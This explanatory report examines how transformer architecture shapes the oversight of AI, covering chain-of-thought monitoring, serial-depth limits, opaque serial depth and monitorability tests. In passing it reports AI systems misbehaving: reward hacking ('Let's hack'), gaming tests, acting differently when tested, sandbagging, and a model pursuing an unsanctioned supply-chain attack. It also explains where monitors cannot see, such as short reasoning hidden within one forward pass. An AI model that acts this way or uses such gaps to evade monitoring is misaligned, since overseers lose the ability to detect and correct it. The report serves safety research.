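# How Model Architecture Affects the Difficulty of Aligning and Overseeing AI

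## What an architecture is and what overseers can read

The architecture of an AI model is the fixed plan of its computation: how many layers it has, how they connect, what each one calculates, and what the model keeps from one step to the next. Engineers choose this plan before training begins, mostly with capability and cost in mind. The plan also determines where information can travel inside the model, and therefore what people can read about what it is doing and why. If a language model can carry out a long calculation only by writing it down, it leaves a record in words. People can read very little of the record when a different design keeps the same calculation in lists of numbers.

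Nearly all of the most advanced AI systems use the transformer architecture, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the main AI companies, universities and safety organisations. Other designs are best understood by comparison with the transformer.

### Architecture, weights, training and surrounding software

Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads (explained below), and each head works with vectors, or lists, of 128 numbers. These figures are part of the model's architecture, or plan. Training sets the model's roughly seven billion adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Reinforcement learning often follows,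 in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Ordinary software surrounds the finished model. It passes the user's request to the model, runs the commands the model writes, saves notes to files and sometimes starts more copies of the model. A company can rewrite this software without changing the model's weights.

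The effects of architecture and training are easy to confuse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) treats pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as separate influences on how well people can monitor a model through its written reasoning. Problems caused by training and by architecture also have different remedies. If readability gets worse during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights. An earlier copy will not help if the architecture never produced readable reasoning, and the developer then has to decide whether to go ahead with the design at all.

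### How a standard transformer works

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token (4,096 numbers long in Llama 2 7B) and combines it with information about the token's position in the sequence. Each layer then revises the vector at every position.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, an attention head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying it with three matrices of weights: a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query at the current position, t, with the key at every position s up to and including t, and uses the results to mix the values:

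output(t) = Σ a(t,s) · value(s), where a(t,s) is proportional to exp( query(t) · key(s) / √d )

Here d is the length of the key, and the head scales the mixing weights a(t,s) so that they add up to one. The head can't use later positions, because the model has to predict them. In the sentence "The bridge closed because it was unsafe", a head might give "bridge" a large weight when processing "it", and so copy information about the bridge to that position. Real heads seldom follow such a clear pattern.

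The second part, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so the vector at each position is a running sum of contributions from all earlier layers.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the vectors computed during it are called the model's activations.

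Information in this design moves up through the layers and forward to later positions. Korbak and colleagues point out that it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text, so a result from the top layer has to become a token before the bottom layer can use it. A transformer therefore has to write out long reasoning at some point. The next section develops this argument.

The key–value cache, or KV cache, stores the keys and values that each layer has already computed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess every earlier token each time it generates a new one. Past queries aren't needed, because each step uses only the current token's query. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes two phases. In prefilling, the model computes keys and values for the whole input in a single forward pass; in decoding, it adds one new set for each token it generates. The weights stay the same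 throughout, while the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) notes.

*Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) calculates that Llama 2 7B needs about one gibibyte of cache for 2,048 tokens. The cache holds 262,144 numbers for each token (2 for keys and values × 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 dimensions), while the token itself is a single choice from a vocabulary. So a transformer does pass a great deal forward that never appears in words. But everything in a standard cache follows from the weights and the text so far. An investigator with the weights and a complete transcript can therefore reconstruct, give or take rounding, the activations that produced it, even if the cache has been deleted. This only takes time.

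### Why alignment leans on oversight

An AI system is aligned with the people who run it when it is trying to do what they want. Confining a system to a secure environment limits the harm it can do if its aims conflict with theirs, but doesn't change those aims.

Nobody knows how to write the right aims directly into the weights. Training rewards outputs that score well, and several different aims can lead to the same outputs. Suppose one coding model has learned to repair faults and another has learned to make the tests pass by any means. The two look the same on every task where repairing the fault is the easiest way to pass. Developers need evidence beyond the score to tell them apart and to know what needs correcting.

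Oversight means collecting that evidence and acting on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, surveyed the field in May 2026. For the survey, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. Taylor's summary defines oversight as "the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties". This is a modest standard, because it doesn't require that the same methods could be made strong enough to train systems more capable than people. It also leaves out correction, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes. Under that paper's definition, overseers must be able to monitor a system and to intervene, by anything from adding a human check to retraining the whole model. This broader definition is more useful for comparing architectures, because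 some designs may make faults easier to remove as well as easier to find.

Taylor and colleagues divide the work by when it happens. In auditing, testers examine a model for dangerous behaviour before it is deployed. Monitoring takes place while the model is running. Investigating begins after something has gone wrong. In October 2026, for instance, UK AISI published an examination of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in an incident at the institute itself. Auditing is of little use if the model changes afterwards, monitoring requires a signal that can be interpreted quickly enough to act on, and investigating requires logs good enough to reproduce what happened.

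### What an overseer can examine

Overseers have three things to look at: what the model does, what it writes while working, and its activations.

Behaviour covers answers, commands, file changes and messages to other systems. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts messages between AI agents as a separate category, and these raise their own problem if they stop being text. Watching behaviour depends on almost nothing in the architecture, so it is the most durable form of oversight, and Taylor calls it a floor. It works when a harmful action is obviously harmful, but much less well when a single step looks innocent or people cannot judge the work. Tests before deployment are also less reliable because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

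A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the working it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers can have a second AI system read this text and flag anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models that were exploiting a flaw in their scoring wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their working. They also explain that the working can reveal more than the answer because reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually scores only the final result, so nothing directly pushes the model to make its steps look good. Taylor ranks the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal now available. It is still an incomplete record, and harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the relevant reasoning in its activations.

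Developers can inspect a model's activations more fully than anyone can inspect a human brain, because they can copy every number in every layer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists activations, along with logs and chains of thought, among the reasons AI work may be easier to audit than the same work done by people. However, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal representations of language models as still largely opaque. The simplest tool for interpreting them is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether some property is present, such as deception in an answer. According to Taylor, some developers have begun to use probes in production, but more ambitious methods remain experimental and could not yet make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

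Taylor personally thinks overseers can usually catch today's models when they deliberately misbehave. UK AISI's report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, many of them unrelated to architecture. Its ratings of these are its authors' judgements, informed by the interviews, and cover only the period before AI research is fully automated. UK AISI says the experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in internal states will replace those that reason in text.

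### Does alignment research need to know the architecture?

In 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether people could do useful work on alignment without knowing what advanced AI would look like. He focused on "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent, and thought that was enough to justify making it the largest focus of alignment research.

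Christiano's main reason was that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as model architecture. He also considered the worst case, in which every possible architecture needs its own solution. Even then, researchers could work on the most likely architecture. If its probability is p, knowing the right architecture in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, or at most two if p is one half. He thought that large architectural decisions were the details most likely to matter, but that there were relatively few of them to consider.

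Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had strong evidence for such a broad claim, and that if it were true, people would need to know early because they would have to rely on coordination to avoid disaster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he still expected systems resembling current ones to be easier to align than MIRI believed.

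A decade later, the bet on familiar methods looks good. The claim that alignment depends only weakly on architecture has held up less well for oversight than for training. A method that rewards preferred answers can move from one architecture to another with modest changes, but overseeing a model through its reasoning requires reasoning that people can read. According to Taylor's summary, current oversight similarly depends on properties that AI systems happen to have.

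### Four routes from architecture to oversight

An architecture can make oversight harder or easier by changing whether reasoning must pass through readable text. A standard transformer has to write out long reasoning, but a design that repeats its layers, or feeds vectors back in place of words, can do more of the reasoning before it writes anything. Many researchers stopped seeing this as hypothetical in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique of this kind (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

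It also matters whether people can trace the internal parts. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same running sum, so a vector deep in the network mixes many unlabeled contributions. Some researchers try to untangle the mixture after training. Others build networks with far fewer connections, or with units that stand for named concepts, hoping there will be less to untangle.

Architecture also affects whether goals, knowledge and action can be separated. They are not separable in an ordinary transformer, where the same weights contribute to recalling a fact, planning a step and choosing a command. According to Korbak and colleagues, training a model's answers to look good may also change its reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning, because the weights that generate the two partly overlap. A more modular system might let developers test a planner separately from the component that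 acts, or remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest intact. Experiments are needed to determine whether the components stay separate during training.

Finally, the system in use may differ from the one testers examined. The weights of today's models normally stay fixed after release, and what a model retains between sessions is mostly readable text. Taylor's summary warns that future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. An audit would then describe the model only as it was when tested. An investigator would need a copy of the model's internal state from the time of an incident, because the transcript and original weights would no longer be enough to reconstruct that state.

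## Why a transformer must write down long reasoning

There are 60 ways to turn a regular twenty-sided die so that it fills the same space. Suppose someone gives a language model the die's starting position and a list of a thousand such turns, and asks for the die's final position. The obvious method is to make one turn at a time and keep track of the result. This work is serial, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. A transformer's architecture limits how much serial work it can do before it has to write something down.

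During a forward pass, layer 12 computes its vectors from the output of layer 11, at the current position and at earlier ones. Each step that builds on an earlier result must therefore happen in a higher layer, so a model with 60 layers can take at most 60 such steps in a row. The key–value cache doesn't remove this limit, because the keys and values that layer 12 stored for earlier tokens also came from layer 11's output. If a result first appears in the output of layer 40, only layers 41 and above can use it, at this position or any later one. The model can pass that result to its lower layers only by writing it out as a token, which all 60 layers can then process.

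Korbak and colleagues based much of their case for monitoring on this layout. They describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory, and argue that the model must write down some intermediate results when a task has enough serial steps. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud on tasks the model could do silently. Training can remove the propensity, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning, but it can't add layers, so the number of serial steps the model can do silently remains limited.

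Their argument also depends on the written text meaning what it appears to mean, which the architecture does not ensure. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human writing gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. They describe this as the default but don't claim it is guaranteed.

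### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theorists study parallel computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that feed their outputs into other gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long a calculation takes when hardware is unlimited.

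Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, using gates that can count their inputs, where the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the way a transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. This parallelism is also the transformer's main practical advantage, because it lets developers train the model efficiently on so much data. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits, so a design that escapes them may be slower to train.

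Writing intermediate tokens loosens the limit by an amount that depends on how many the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares chains of these tokens that grow at different rates with the input length, n. A chain that grows as log n adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it would help. With a chain proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Tracking the die is a task of this kind. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. The results for the longer chains require a small change to how a standard transformer normalises its vectors.

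Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can do anything a circuit of T gates can do if it writes out T steps. They also trained small models on four tasks. A shallow model could learn modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, without a chain of thought. On the three tasks that theorists believe to be serial (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits), models without a chain needed great depth or failed. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

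These theorems don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. They are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a real transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. Their negative results are also mainly about exact solutions, so a model might still be right most of the time.

Many of the results also depend on unproven assumptions. For example, a transformer can't solve every system of linear equations in one pass if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Theorists expect that it is smaller, but nobody has proved it. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves without such assumptions that a transformer with L layers can apply L functions in sequence only if the width of its vectors grows as a power of the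 input length. The paper describes this as the first unconditional limit on multi-layer transformers of the type used in language models, but it too concerns growth and doesn't set a limit for any particular size.

### Removing the chain from trained models

The die problem, which mathematicians call the word problem of the group A₅, is a good test because complexity theory predicts that shallow circuits can do little better than guess on long inputs. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on it from scratch. Models that wrote the running result after every turn had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (1/60, or 0.0167).

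He and colleagues also trained models to answer without a chain of thought. Models with two layers could follow about 8 turns, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110, but they failed beyond those lengths. The researchers supplied the correct running result at every position during training, so poor feedback doesn't explain the failures.

A model can follow more turns than it has layers, probably by combining neighbouring turns in pairs, all at once, and then combining the pairs. So a 60-layer model can sometimes do more than 60 steps of reasoning in one pass without writing them down. How many it can do depends on how far the task can be rearranged to run in parallel.

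Filler tokens don't extend the limit on sequential computation. A model that prints a row of dots before answering can calculate at more positions in parallel, but the dots' content is fixed, so they carry no results back to the first layer. As He and colleagues proved, replacing the chain of thought with anything that ignores its content reduces accuracy to what a shallow circuit could achieve. This holds for every transformer, regardless of how it was trained or whether people could have understood the chain.

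The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. He and colleagues gave the problem in words to open Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. On lists of four turns, the largest scored 0.62 when it could finish its chain of thought, while no model scored above 0.030 without one. But without a chain, the models did just as badly on two easier groups, which a shallow circuit can solve completely, and even a tiny transformer trained for the task can handle four turns. Qwen3 evidently relies on writing for this task, but a shortage of layers can't be the reason.

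The results on mathematics benchmarks need the same caution. Erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by between 0.52 and 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.82 on the harder AIME 2024. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems. Also, when a model that has learned to reason at length before answering is cut off, it may do worse than its layers would allow.

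### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a poor way to compare architectures, because "layer" has no agreed definition and some layers do much more computation than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth instead. This is roughly the length of the longest calculation a system can do between one point that people can read and the next.

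Their definition starts from a circuit whose wires each carry one number. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it can apply a function to a single number. (The formal conditions are that the two-number operations are associative and that the one-number functions are analytic in pieces.) The same network corresponds to many different circuits, so its depth is that of the shallowest one:

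Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

Circuits count only if their size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this restriction, a huge lookup table with an answer for every possible input would make any calculation look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then join all the forward passes that produce an answer into one large circuit and mark certain nodes as interpretable. The prompt and the final output always count, and so, for today's language models, do the tokens of the chain of thought. For each interpretable node u, let f_u be the function that computes it from the interpretable nodes immediately before it. Then:

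Opaque serial depth = maximum, over interpretable nodes u, of Depth(f_u)

In a standard transformer, every token is an interpretable node, so the opaque serial depth (the longest run of serial computation that can't be read) is the depth of one forward pass, however long the answer is. This depth increases if the model repeats layers, feeds vectors back in place of words, carries a recurrent state along the text, or stores vectors between sessions.

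Finding the shallowest circuit for a computation is generally intractable, so researchers write down one circuit that performs it and measure its depth, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A gate can add only two numbers, so adding four takes two levels. The first level adds the numbers in pairs, and the second adds the two sums.

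- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights at the same time (1), adds the products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. Depth therefore grows very slowly with a network's width and in proportion to its number of layers.

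### The depth of Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied this method to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In the table, T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
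| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the model's depth. The other four attend to the whole text and add 151 + 2 log₂ T each, where T is the text's length in tokens. Looking up the input token adds 19, a final normalisation 17 and the output step 12. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, which is 4,490 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, with the logarithm rounded up to 15. Doubling the length would add only 8. The 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B but only 2.6 times the depth.

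These calculations took hours of checking, so the researchers also released a program that does them in seconds from a model's code. It needs only the architecture, so developers can run it before training the model. The program misses some shortcuts, and its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those worked out by hand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so adding more of them adds parameters but little or no depth. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, which has 91 billion parameters (about 11 billion active for any one token), compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary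 ones.

That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers against Gemma's 48, and its vectors are about half as wide. The program also measured it at 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length of about 128,000. The difference in length matters little, since cutting Gemma 3 12B to 512 tokens lowers the hand-derived bound by only 128. The number of layers matters much more, and a developer could also build an ordinary model with 28 layers.

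### Deciding which tokens count by their origin

The result of any such calculation depends on which nodes people mark as interpretable. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training, when nobody yet knows how readable a model's reasoning will turn out to be. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore judge tokens by where they came from. They call a token "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

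- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code, images and text written by other models.
- Later training hasn't added new kinds of output. Invented vocabulary and vectors don't count, though a few markers with an assigned meaning, such as one that ends a text, are fine.
- Developers haven't altered the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data, for example as an encoding of its activations.
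- Training doesn't backpropagate through the token. Backpropagation traces an error backwards through a calculation to work out how to adjust it. If it ran through the tokens, it could reshape them in small steps into whatever was most useful to the next forward pass, regardless of what they meant to a reader.

Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions imply the last one, but they state it separately because they see breaking it as an especially likely way for reasoning to become unreadable. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break any of the conditions, because the tokens still count as readable even if training turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this definition to separate changes in architecture from the effects of training.

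They also use different gates. Any function that turns two 32-bit values into one counts as a single gate, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Most of this comes from the long sums in each layer. The four log₂ d terms come from steps that sum over the width of the vector: making the queries, keys and values, combining the output of the attention heads, and the two steps of the feed-forward block. Mixing the values requires a sum over the text, which gives log₂ S. The constant 17 covers the remaining operations, assuming attention heads of about 128 numbers and a feed-forward block four times as wide as the vectors.

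In a model with 60 layers, vectors of width 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 gates in sequence, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text would raise the total to 5,220, doubling the width to 5,400, and doubling the number of layers to 10,320. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole calculation can pass through roughly 50 million gates in sequence, but still at most 5,160 between one written token and the next.

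The depth figure for this 60-layer model can't be compared with the 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, because the two papers count different gates. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the same Gemma model because their more flexible gates can do several simple operations at once and handle two 16-bit numbers as a single value, and because they found more calculations that could run in parallel.

### How quickly depth is growing

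Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so doubling a model's depth takes about 14 times as many active parameters. They combine this with estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and with a common rule that parameter count should grow as the square root of computing power. Depth would then grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

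No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on their measure. They don't know the figures for closed models, but would be surprised if any had more than twice that. Developers have mostly obtained longer serial reasoning by having models write more, which leaves the opaque part unchanged. Ordinary scaling therefore does little to weaken the argument of Korbak and colleagues, but a change of architecture could add more depth in one release than years of scaling would.

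### What a depth figure leaves open

An upper bound on depth limits how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, but doesn't show that the model does any. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a shallow circuit could do the whole task, but training failed to find it, and models trained without a chain of thought reached only a quarter of full accuracy on lists of 128. Sheffield and colleagues attribute 12,200 levels of depth in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, to a procedure that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. This procedure has no learned weights, so it can't contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard its inclusion as a flaw in the measure and suggest that a better one might count paths with very little computation less heavily.

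A low figure is reassuring only for behaviour that needs long serial reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious risks, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another computer, fall into this category because they require planning and avoiding detection. But they treat this as an open question, and some harmful actions need hardly any thought. Even on a hard task, a model might write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do a short, incriminating part within a forward pass.

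A reader can see every intermediate result and still not understand how the model reached it. If a model writes "so the trains meet at 4.20", the reader learns a value that the model can use later, but may not learn the method that produced it. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an interpretable node as a snapshot of a calculation. Chains of thought often show more of the method because they imitate the way people explain themselves, but opaque serial depth doesn't take this into account.

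Missing steps are a problem for automated monitors too. He and colleagues show that a grader that scores a chain in a single forward pass can check it only if each step follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps. If the chain skips serial work, the grader would have to redo that work, but it lacks the depth to do so. A monitor that writes out its own reasoning can do more serial work.

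Finally, people have to decide what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge has no clean definition. They suggest checking whether someone who sees only the intermediate text can answer questions about what the model was doing. They also suggest replacing the text with a paraphrase. If performance drops, the model may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop.

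The two groups disagree about models that pass forward a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable, since they consist of known tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque, because the model never received a mixture as input during pretraining. If the 60-layer model reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth would be 5,160 under the first rule and about 5.2 million under the second, with the same gates used for both calculations.

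## How much models reason without writing, and what training contributes

A transformer's depth limits how much serial reasoning it can do in one forward pass, but a trained model may do much less than that limit allows. Overseers need to know how much a particular model reasons without writing, and whether the text it does write contains what they are looking for, both of which depend heavily on training.

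### What models can do without a chain of thought

One broad measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure a no-CoT time horizon, testers make the model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The gap between this horizon and the one measured with written reasoning indicates how much the model gains from writing.

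In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's time horizon on mathematics was "much higher" with a chain of thought than without one. The company removed the figures from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how wide the gap is or whether it is narrowing from one model to the next. Human working time, the unit for these horizons, is also a loose guide to serial depth. A person might spend an hour on a problem that a model solves by recalling a theorem or by doing many small calculations in parallel.

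Puzzles with a known number of steps give a clearer measure of how much a model can reason without writing. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches extend from a central node. The model receives the list of connections and the node at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the route back from the end. Longer branches take more steps.

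A tiny transformer trained on the task from scratch managed three steps in a single forward pass. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt and its reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a depth counted as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Models trained to write out the route solved graphs of twenty steps, the longest tested, after 20 training updates.

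A shortage of layers doesn't explain the low numbers. Adding layers to the tiny transformer made no difference, and language models that had learned on five-step graphs could also handle some graphs of up to eight steps, even though training directly on six, seven or eight steps never got them above chance. Xu and colleagues discuss earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps without writing them out, after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. In *The Depth Ceiling*, each model trained at only one depth and learned only when it got the whole route right, so it couldn't build up from easier cases.

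The practical limit on silent reasoning can therefore be well below the architectural limit. This helps monitoring today, but it is a weaker safeguard than a proven limit based on depth, because a better training schedule might raise the practical limit without any change to the architecture.

Larger models also do more reasoning without writing it down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gave five Qwen3 models short phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the models with 14 billion parameters or more succeeded consistently. That task requires planning only a word or two ahead. Over longer stretches, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that a model's activations generally contain little information about the reasoning it has yet to write, except on tasks with a very regular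 structure. So models probably write most chains of thought without having fully planned them in advance.

Filler tokens can help a model even without a chain of thought, because they allow extra parallel calculation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 advanced models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Inserting the same meaningless sequence, such as a list of animals, before every answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though accuracy stayed below what an ordinary chain of thought achieves. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger effect that Greenblatt found in Gemini 3 Pro. On questions that require three facts in sequence, 300 counting tokens raised the model's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent.

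Some of this gain may not come from hidden reasoning. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question, and the benefit remained. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler better, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, but neither method produced a lasting benefit in tests after training.

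### Having to write and tending to write

A model's architecture limits how much serial computation it can do in one forward pass, so the model has to write out reasoning that needs more. Training determines how much of that capacity the model has learned to use, and also what it tends to write even when it doesn't have to. Whether a particular model has to write out a seven-step plan therefore depends partly on its training.

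Monitoring deserves more trust when a task requires a model to write out its reasoning than when the model only tends to do so. Current models generally struggle to hide required reasoning from a monitor, although they show some signs of improving. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies on the tendency useful but generally not robust, and they say it is unclear how many of monitoring's successes so far came from each case.

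A new architecture could remove the need for models to write out complex reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes what developers should publish about five conditions that monitoring depends on. One is that a chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, and the paper lists a move to latent reasoning as the way this condition fails.

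Anthropic makes a deliberately modest claim about Mythos Preview, based on the model's need to write out long reasoning. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. But if the model's text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, Anthropic expects that the model isn't doing sophisticated sequential reasoning about it beyond what fits in one forward pass. The model should therefore be much worse at covert work than at open work wherever long reasoning helps. This is less reassuring about subtle sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because that may take very little reasoning.

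### Testing what a monitor can find out

Guan and colleagues released a set of monitorability tests in 2025 that other researchers have since adopted. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour accurately. The monitor is usually another language model. The tests come in three kinds, which Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, illustrate with the versions they ran:

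- An intervention test changes the prompt and asks whether the monitor can detect the effect. The testers might add a hint that points to one answer of a difficult science question, then check whether the reasoning reveals that the hint influenced the model.
- A process test asks which steps the model took. For physics questions with known solutions, the monitor lists the theorems that the model applied, and the testers count how often it finds a complete solution path behind a correct answer.
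- An outcome-property test asks the monitor to predict something about the final answer from the reasoning alone. In one, the model must answer a question about a chart that the testers have removed, and the monitor predicts whether it will admit that the chart is missing or bluff.

Scoring an intervention test takes some care, because a model that chooses the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set out the calculation. Let p₁ be the probability of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the probability without it. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have influenced is:

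R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model picks answer B 20 per cent of the time without the hint and 50 per cent of the time with it. Then R is 0.3/0.5, so the hint influenced at least 60 per cent of the B answers given with it. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 per cent of all those B answers, the score is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Guan and colleagues also check for false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that always reported the hint's influence would score perfectly.

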